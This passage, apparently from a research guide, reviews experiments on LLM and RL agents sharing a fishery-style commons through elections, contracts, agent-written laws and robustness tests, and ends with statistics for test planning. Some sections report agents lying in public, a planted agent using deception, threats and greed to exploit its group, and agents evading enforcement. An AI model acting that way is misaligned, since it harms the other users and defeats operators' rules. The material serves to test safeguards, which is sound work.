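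The voters chose sensibly. When there was one candidate of each kind, prosocial and altruistic candidates won most of the votes, and competitive ones often got none. But the losing candidates stayed in the group and kept fishing. In those groups, GPT-4o's competitive candidates took an average of 11.5 tons per round, nearly twice the sustainable share of 6.25 tons, which partly explains the lower equality.

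This also makes the comparison harder to interpret. Groups with elections contain four agents with special personalities, groups with an appointed leader contain one, and leaderless groups contain none. Some of the gain over leaderless groups may come from adding agents that care about the group, regardless of who leads. A fairer control would keep the same eight agents but hold no election.

Elections also depend on honest candidates. Faulkner and colleagues repeated the runs with instructions that allowed agents to lie in public. When most candidates were self-interested, the share of GPT-4o groups that survived all six rounds fell from 50% to 10%.

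### Signing a contract

In the first three forms, an agent can agree to a limit and then exceed it. A contract changes what the agent gains by exceeding the limit. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) studies contracts between reinforcement learners. One agent proposes transfers of reward between the agents, based on what each agent does. Any agent can veto the proposal. If all accept, the program makes the transfers automatically.

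Their first example is a prisoner's dilemma with a contract under which a defector pays 1.5 to a cooperator. The table gives an agent's reward when its partner cooperates, then when its partner defects:

| Agent's choice | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1, −3 | −1, −1.5 |
| Defect | 0, −2 | −1.5, −2 |

The contract changes each agent's best choice from defecting to cooperating, whatever its partner does. Both agents gain by signing, because otherwise both would defect and get −2.

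At the lake, the contract could require anyone who takes more than 10 tons in a month to give the excess to the others. An agent that takes 15 tons then keeps only 10, and fewer fish remain for the next month. If everyone would overfish without the contract, an agent that vetoes it ends up with 20 tons over the year instead of 120, so even a selfish agent should sign.

Christoffersen and colleagues proved that this works in general if agents can observe everything and write sufficiently detailed contracts. Selfish agents that make only credible threats then always reach the highest possible total reward. The argument goes as follows:

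1. The other agents accept any contract that leaves them at least as well off as they would be without one.
2. The proposer can therefore offer them just that much and keep the rest.
3. The larger the total, the more the proposer keeps, so it proposes a contract that makes the total as large as possible.

This also means that the proposer gets the whole gain from the contract. At the lake, a contract would keep the stock safe, but the other four agents would get 20 tons each, the same as without one, and the proposer would get the remaining 520 of the year's 600 tons.

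Christoffersen and colleagues used their contract method to train groups of two, four and eight agents. In complex games, including the commons harvest game and the river-cleaning game, these agents did about as well as a single controller that chose everyone's actions, or better. The controller probably did worse in some cases because it had to learn about every combination of actions at once. Contracts still need monitoring, since the program has to detect who took too much before it can transfer any payments.

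### Contracts compared with other mechanisms

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested whether language models can write such contracts themselves. They put six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, into four social dilemmas with two or three players, and told each to maximise its own points. They compared contracts with three other mechanisms:

- Under repetition, the same players meet again and remember recent rounds.
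- Under reputation, players change partners and see a record of each new partner's past behaviour.
- Under mediation, players can let a program choose for them, knowing in advance what it will do. At the lake, such a program might take 10 tons for each agent if all five use it, and as much as it can for its users otherwise.

For contracts and mediation, each agent drafted a proposal and the agents voted on which to use. The table gives the average payoff on a scale from 0%, what players get if all defect, to 100%, what they get if all cooperate. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which users gradually switched to the models that earned the most.

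| Mechanism | All models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners | 23% | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% | not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, nearly all the models defected, whether or not they reasoned first. Every mechanism can in theory support full cooperation (for reputation, the proof covers the version with the longer record), so the differences in results come largely from how well the models used them. Contracts probably did best because they leave agents the least to work out. Once a good contract is in force, an agent does better by cooperating whatever the others do, so it no longer has to predict them.

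Competition between models drove out the more cooperative ones when there was no mechanism, but with repetition, mediation or contracts, it drove out those that failed to cooperate when cooperation was to their advantage.

In the public goods game, 94% of proposed contracts made cooperation the best choice whatever the others did. In a trust game, where the two players have different roles, most models' proposals worked only 50% to 67% of the time. Users of a real resource also differ in their needs and positions, so the trust game may be the better guide to how such contracts would work in practice.

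None of these games has a stock, and all are small. Unanimous agreement becomes harder to reach as a group grows. If each agent independently accepts a contract with 95% probability, all agents in a group of five accept it 77% of the time, but all agents in a group of 20 accept it only 36% of the time. A majority vote avoids this problem but lets the majority impose rules on the rest.

### Agents that write laws

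Rehm tested majority rule on the lake described earlier, where each of five agents needs 7 tons a round to stay in the game. After each harvest, the agents make laws as follows:

1. They discuss the situation, and each may propose a law, written as a short computer program. A law can change catch limits, fines, the agents' savings, a shared treasury or who belongs to the group.
2. A checker runs the law on a copy of the lake. It rejects laws that create resources from nothing or set a catch limit so low that an agent would starve. The author has two chances to correct the law.
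3. The agents see a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects, and then vote.
4. If a majority approves, the law takes effect and runs every round until the agents amend or repeal it.

Rehm compared these groups with groups that could only talk, on three versions of the lake. The first can replace 50 tons in every round. The second shrinks until it can replace 32.5 tons, slightly less than the group needs, so the group can survive only by saving some of its early surplus. The third shrinks until it can replace only 28 tons.

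A run counts as intact if it lasts 12 rounds and nobody starves, even if the agents voted members out. Each figure covers 40 runs, five for each of eight models:

| Lake's final yield per round | Intact with talk only | Intact with laws |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tons | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| 32.5 tons | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 28 tons | 0% | 2.5% |

The improvement in the first row is promising but uncertain. Its uncorrected *p*-value is .035, but Rehm made six such comparisons, and correcting for this raises it to .211. The effect also differed between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents depleted the lake in every run when they could only talk, but kept the group intact in four of five runs when they could make laws. With the same change, Mistral Small 4 fell from three intact runs to one.

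The laws barely changed how often groups took more than the lake could replace, which happened in 20.8% of rounds with talk only and 19.8% with laws. The extra survival may therefore have come from groups exceeding that limit by less, or repairing the damage sooner.

Under scarcity, the ability to make laws had no significant effect on survival. Rehm then tried three changes on the poorest lake. Letting one agent pass laws without a vote raised the share of intact runs from 2.5% to 15.0%, an increase that could be due to chance. Extended reasoning raised the share to 27.5%, and so did a treasury that started with 100 tons, though the two worked in different ways.

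In all 11 intact runs with extended reasoning, the agents removed members. Four agents need exactly 28 tons, so a group that loses one member early can live on what the lake replaces. Agents with extended reasoning proposed only slightly more laws to remove members than agents without it (156 versus 147), but they passed 47 of them, compared with 5.

Ten of the 11 intact runs with the treasury kept all five members. A shortfall of 7 tons a round adds up to at most 84 tons over 12 rounds, so the treasury's 100 tons could cover it. The agents still had to pass a law to share out the treasury, and many groups failed to do this in time or overfished anyway. For a designer, the advantage of a reserve is that agents don't have to decide whom to remove.

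### Why laws that named a member failed

Agents often proposed removing members but rarely approved it. Across the three lakes, they passed only 1.6% of the laws that would remove someone immediately, compared with 35.4% of catch limits. Proposers seldom targeted a particular agent. Nearly all of these laws set a condition for removal, such as having too little to survive, and a list of the law's effects showed the proposer whom it would remove. Without extended reasoning, proposers voted for their own law 66% of the time when it would remove others and 19% of the time when it would remove the proposer.

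Agents rejected laws for reasons beyond self-interest. When scarcity was most severe, even agents that a law would have spared approved it only 18% of the time. Most of these laws would also have removed at least two members at once, which is a drastic step.

Laws that would remove an agent only in a later crisis passed more often. The checker lists a law's effects by running it on the lake as it is now, so the list for such a law shows no removal. To test whether this mattered, Rehm took a law from one of the runs and varied when it would remove an agent. Voters approved it 8.3% of the time when the ballot named an agent that the law would remove at once, and 54.7% when the removal was deferred and the ballot named nobody.

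The voters had not simply missed the removal. Two-thirds of those who voted on the deferred version mentioned it in their reasons. A follow-up experiment varied timing and naming separately:

| | Removal at once | Removal in a later crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Ballot names no one | 15.0% | 55.0% |
| Ballot names the agent | 9.3% | 33.0% |

Timing mattered more than naming. This is partly reasonable, because a law that removes someone only in a crisis may never remove anyone. Of the 66 deferred laws that passed in the simulations, only 24 were in runs that later removed a member. The gap between 8.3% and 54.7% therefore reflects what the laws do as well as how they are presented.

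Naming the agent that a law would remove is a cleaner test of presentation, because the law stays the same. When removal was deferred, naming mainly affected the vote of the agent named. Approval fell from 53.8% to 15.3% when the ballot named the voter, but only from 56.1% to 50.6% when it named another agent. When the ballot named no one, agents were about as willing to approve a law that would remove them as one that would remove another agent.

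### How to word a ballot

A list of immediate effects poorly describes a law that applies in future rounds. The checker could run each law on several possible lakes, including a nearly empty one, and list what would happen in each. Voters would then see the possible removal even if it would not happen immediately.

All proposals should also be shown to voters in the same format. When Rehm replaced the one-sentence summary with the law's full code, approval of the deferred removal fell from 74% to 35%. But approval of a harmless version of the same law also fell, from 81% to 45%. Showing voters a summary of one law and the code of another would therefore mislead them, even if both were accurate.

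Agents could vote on the criteria for removal before a crisis, when nobody knows whom the rule will affect. This makes it harder to vote purely out of self-interest. The ballot should state that the rule can remove members, including the voter, because otherwise the designer gets approval by leaving out that risk.

A designer can check a result by having the same agents vote on the same law in two or three equivalent wordings. If the outcome changes, the vote doesn't show whether the agents support the law.

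### What carries over from human self-government

Agents can draft rules far faster than people can. In Rehm's main runs, each group of five produced about 18 valid proposals within at most 12 rounds, and a program could test them all before the vote. A village that wants to try a new rule may have to wait a season for the result. Agents can therefore adapt their rules quickly, provided their votes reflect a stable judgement of what the group needs.

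However, whoever writes the agents' instructions may influence the result of a vote more than the agents do. In another experiment, Rehm asked agents to vote on a law that would remove them from a lake that could not support everyone. They approved it 34% of the time. Approval rose to 91% when the instructions began with a note about duty to the community, and fell to 2.5% when they began with a note about self-interest. The community note also endorsed such removals and promised that sacrifice would be rewarded, so it did more than change the tone.

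The agents responded to procedure, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to apply Ostrom's principles. A note that removal required a documented violation and an earlier warning lowered approval for removing another agent by 28 percentage points. The law on the ballot met neither requirement, so the voters were right to object. A note that the removed agent would not survive lowered approval by only 10 points.

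A majority vote among agents can also carry less information than one among villagers. In each of Rehm's simulations, one model played all five agents. In the voting experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, run without extended reasoning, each gave the same vote every time Rehm repeated a question. Five votes from copies of one model may therefore contain little more information than one. If different operators share the resource, votes should count per operator, as quotas should.

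These experiments don't show whether agents follow a rule better because they chose it, since every group that had laws had also written them. To separate the two effects, a tester could take each law one group passes and impose it on a second group. If both groups manage the lake equally well, the benefit comes from the content of the rule. A designer could then let one group draft rules in a simulation and impose the best ones on the agents that use the real resource.

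## Testing whether the rules hold when the agents change

A rule that works for one group of agents may fail when operators replace their models, new agents join, or someone rewrites the instructions. Before relying on a rule, a tester should make these changes on purpose, preferably one at a time so that it's clear which change caused a failure.

| Change | What to keep the same | What counts against the rule |
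|---|---|---|
| A selfish newcomer | The other agents and the resource | The newcomer empties the resource, or the others stop obeying |
| Unfamiliar partners | The resource and the rule | Agents obey only among partners they know |
| A stronger model | The instructions and the resource | Agents find ways around the rule that weaker ones missed |
| A larger group | The amount of the resource per agent | Overuse rises although nobody has less |
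| A poorer resource | The agents and their number | Agents obey only while it costs them little |
| A reworded prompt | All the numbers | The result depends on the wording |

### A selfish newcomer

Piatti and colleagues tested the first of these changes in GovSim, using GPT-4o. Four agents shared a fishery for three months, and then a fifth joined without having seen what happened before. The researchers told it that it wanted to make money and did not care whether any fish were left. The only rules were whatever limits the first four had agreed on.

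| | Without newcomer | With newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Survival rate | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| Average survival time, months | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| Average gain per agent, units | 66.0 | 34.8 |
| Equality | 94.4% | 71.7% |

At the lake, all five groups survived with or without the newcomer. In one run there, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month and cut back after the others explained their limit. Survival fell from one group in five to none on the pasture, and from two in five to none at the river. The overall drop is therefore only three groups out of 15, and a difference at least this large would occur about 46% of the time if the newcomer had no effect.

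The newcomer can't have caused every collapse either. The river groups lasted 3.4 months on average, so at least one must have failed before the newcomer's first harvest in month four. The drop in gain may also be overstated. Five agents that use up 100 units get about 20 each, but the reported averages for the pasture and the river are 11.5 and 12.0, perhaps because they leave out what the agents took before the newcomer arrived.

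A useful control would be a newcomer that arrives in the same month as the selfish one but has the same instructions as the other agents. Comparing the two newcomers would separate the effect of selfishness from the effect of a new arrival.

### An agent that others can't persuade

Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, made the test harder by putting one uncooperative agent in a GovSim group of four. Before each run, a language model wrote several plans for what this agent would take and say each month, and chose the one that scored best on criteria such as the agent's gain and how persuasive its messages were. It revised the plan after each month's conversation to keep the agent on course. The plans covered six behaviours: greed, deception, threats, punishment, moving first to set the terms, and panic buying.

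| Model | Survival rate, all cooperative | Survival rate, one uncooperative agent | Months survived, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 20% | 12, 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 0% | 12, 5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 80% | 0% | 10, 3.5 |
| Mistral Large | 33% | 20% | 6.7, 4.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20% | 0% | 8, 2.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0% | 1, 1 |

The models that did best on their own lost the most, but they aren't necessarily easier to exploit. Mistral-7B's groups couldn't lose anything, because they ruined the resource in the first month anyway.

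Greed and moving first caused the fastest collapses. Punishment did the least damage because the punisher held back until another agent took too much. But in one plan, the punisher then took 40 units every month for the rest of the run, so a single mistake by an honest agent could ruin the resource.

In one of the greedy plans, the agent takes 25 units a month for as long as it can. If the other three take 10 each, the group empties the resource in the fourth month. The three could prevent this by cutting their catch to about 8 units each, but the greedy agent would then get about three times as much as each of them. If a program refused requests above the limit, they would not have to choose between taking less and losing the resource. Kulshreshtha and colleagues did not test any remedies, so their figures show how much damage a rule has to prevent. A tester could repeat their runs with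 this limit enforced.

Another option is to raise the number of selfish agents step by step, which shows whether the group's welfare declines gradually or collapses at some point. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* does this for every mixture from no selfish agents to all selfish agents, with 200 randomly drawn groups per mixture.

### Partners the agents have not met

Melting Pot tests agents alongside unfamiliar ones in two ways. In resident mode, the tested agents are the majority and have to stay cooperative when unfamiliar agents join. In visitor mode, they are the minority and have to adapt to how the others behave. A tester needs both modes because taking too much may do little harm when one agent does it but ruin the resource when most do.

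*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest whose final round tested agents from 23 teams on 51 unseen scenarios. Eight teams beat the best earlier method. The winner wrote a separate set of rules for each of the four environments instead of training its agents. The score counted only the tested agents' rewards, and high-scoring teams often left the unfamiliar agents they played with badly off. In one episode, two agents from the same team removed the only unfamiliar agent and then shared the territory. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the results in *Beyond the high score* and found that the top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that did not require cooperation.

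The contest's four environments did not include the commons harvest game, so we cannot tell from it whether agents would preserve a stock among strangers. The contest did demonstrate that a tester should record what both the strangers and the tested agents get.

In *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024) used the commons harvest game to put three agents built on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 on a map with two trained bots that overharvest and attack their neighbours. The LLM agents could have protected the apples by removing the bots with the game's beam and leaving the last apple on each tree. They were inclined to cooperate but did not seem to understand how to do so effectively.

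A later contest tested language-model agents in negotiations, strikes and similar situations, none of which involves a stock of a shared resource. All entries used the same small model, Gemma 2. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report an average score of 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents did worse when a scenario required them to discourage antisocial behaviour, as resource users must if they enforce a rule themselves. Several participants said their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios than on the unseen ones. Anyone testing a rule should therefore keep some partner agents out of the tests until the rule is final.

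Groups that mix different models can also fail because one agent contributes too little. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Nguyen-Lam and Han (2026) studied groups of six agents that had to collect a target amount over ten rounds or risk losing what they had left. In the mixed groups, one agent's shortfall in the last round could make an otherwise successful group fail.

### The same problem in different words

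GovSim's three scenarios have the same arithmetic, so they also show how much the wording matters. The table gives the number of groups that survived, out of five:

| Model | Lake | Pasture | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 3 | 4 | 0 |

A tester who used only the lake would have rated GPT-4-turbo as perfectly safe, although its groups never preserved the pasture. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the lake is easier because agents only have to think about fish, not both sheep and grass. But this doesn't explain why Claude-3 Opus did best on the pasture.

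Smaller changes, such as rewording the prompt, can matter too. Huynh and colleagues found that, in the version without risk, most models contributed less when the prompt said that only their own payoff mattered. A more neutral rewording did not have this effect. Spreading the runs over several wordings is therefore better than repeating one wording many times. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* does this with four synonyms for each attitude, such as "selfish" and "opportunistic".

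### How many runs a test needs

GPT-4o's survival rate of 53.3% means that 8 of 15 runs survived. If *p* is the observed rate and *n* the number of runs, a 95% interval for the true rate is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

This gives an interval of roughly 30% to 75%. With the newcomer, 5 of 15 runs survived, and the interval is 15% to 58%, which overlaps widely with the first. Both intervals are too narrow because they pool three very different scenarios.

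To compare two versions of a test, the tester first decides how large a difference would matter. If the true survival rates are *a* and *b*, with mean *m*, each version needs about

*n* = (1.96√(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.842√(*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)))² / (*a* − *b*)²

runs. The test then has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none.

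| Survival rates to tell apart | Runs per version |
|---|---|
| 50% and 90% | 20 |
| 50% and 75% | 58 |
| 53.3% and 33.3%, as in the newcomer test | 96 |
| 50% and 60% | 388 |

Most studies of language-model agents use far fewer runs. Curvo and colleagues ran each repeated GovSim experiment three times. With three runs per version, even a change from no survivals to three is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.10). Piatti and colleagues used five runs per scenario, and Rehm used five per model. With five runs, the difference must be at least four survivals to be significant. A rule that raised the true survival rate from 50% to 75% would produce a significant result about 6% of the time.

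Pairing runs can reduce the number a test needs. Rehm paired each run that had laws with a talk-only run that used the same model and random seed. On the richest lake, the two runs had the same outcome in 25 of the 40 pairs, the run with laws did better in 12, and the talk-only run did better in 3. If these are the true proportions, 56 pairs would give 80% power, compared with 71 runs per version without pairing.

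Runs also have to be independent. Piatti and colleagues set their models to give the most likely answer each time, so their five runs may contain less information than five independent ones. For reinforcement learners, each independent run has to be a separate training run. The Melting Pot contest measured each main entry over 80 episodes per scenario, which shows a lot about those particular agents but little about what would happen if a team retrained them.

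### A worked test plan

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a catch limit will protect GovSim's lake from five agents for 12 months. The plan varies three things:

- Capability: one model at low or high reasoning effort.
- Scarcity: the fish left in the lake either double each month or grow by only half, so the sustainable yield is 50 or about 33 tons.
- The rule: off or on. When it is on, the agents may share only the fish above the amount needed to refill the lake, which is 50 tons in the rich lake and 67 in the poor one. A program inspects half of all harvests at random and fines any excess three times over, so overuse doesn't pay on average.

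This makes eight combinations. Running each one 64 times, spread evenly over four wordings of the prompt, gives 512 runs. In 2024, Piatti and colleagues put the cost of a 12-month run with GPT-4o at about $5. At that price the whole plan would cost about $2,600, though high reasoning effort would cost more.

| Question | Comparison | Runs compared |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule help these agents on this lake? | Rule on and off, at one effort level on one lake | 64 and 64 |
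| Do more capable agents overuse the lake more when there is no rule? | High and low effort, with the rule off | 128 and 128 |
| Does the rule work less well for more capable agents? | The rule's effect at high effort minus its effect at low effort | All 512 |
| Does the rule work less well under scarcity? | The rule's effect on the poor lake minus its effect on the rich one | All 512 |

The tester should choose the main comparison before starting, because if there are many comparisons, some will look significant by chance. Here the main comparison should be the third, which statisticians call the interaction between rule and capability.

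The interaction also determines the number of runs needed. With *n* runs per combination, the variance is at most 0.25/*n* for each survival rate and for the rule's effect at one effort level, averaged over both lakes. The difference between the effects at two effort levels therefore has a variance of at most 0.5/*n*. For 80% power, this difference must be 2.8 times its standard error, √(0.5/*n*). Detecting a difference of 25 percentage points thus takes 63 runs per combination, while detecting an average effect of the same size would take 16.

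### Why the interaction matters more than the averages

Suppose the survival rates, averaged over both lakes, came out like this:

| Reasoning effort | Rule off | Rule on | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 90% | +50 points |
| High | 80% | 60% | −20 points |
| Average | 60% | 75% | +15 points |

On average, survival is higher with the rule, and slightly higher with more capable (high-effort) agents, at 70% against 65%. But combining high effort with the rule gives 60% survival, which is worse than high effort without the rule or low effort with it, so someone who read only the averages would choose a worse combination. This could happen if capable agents had been agreeing on limits themselves, but treated the fine as a risk worth taking once the rule existed.

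Operators usually replace their models with stronger ones, so they need to know whether a rule will still work after the upgrade. An average over two models can't show this, because it can hide differences between them. Rehm's results hint at such differences. On the richest lake, the power to make laws raised survival for five of the eight models and lowered it for one, but five runs per model are too few to be sure.

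An interaction can be harmless. If capable agents already survive 95% of the time without a rule, the rule can add at most 5 percentage points. The tester therefore needs to check both the survival rate with the rule on and the change the rule makes.

### Results that should stop deployment

The tester should set the required survival rate in advance. If it is 90%, any of these results should stop deployment:

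- More than one of the 64 runs closest to the planned use collapses. With one collapse, the 95% interval starts at about 92%, but with two it starts at 89%.
- Survival at high effort is clearly lower with the rule than without it.
- The stock is still falling at the end of most surviving runs, so the rule may only have delayed the collapse.
- The stock falls by more than the recorded catches explain, which suggests that agents are getting around the program.
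- Survival misses the required rate after the tester adds a selfish newcomer, unfamiliar partners, more agents or a new wording. Each of these changes needs another 64 runs with the rule on.

An inconclusive result should also delay deployment, because a test with too few runs can easily miss a real failure. Whenever the model changes, the tester should repeat at least the 64 runs closest to the planned use.
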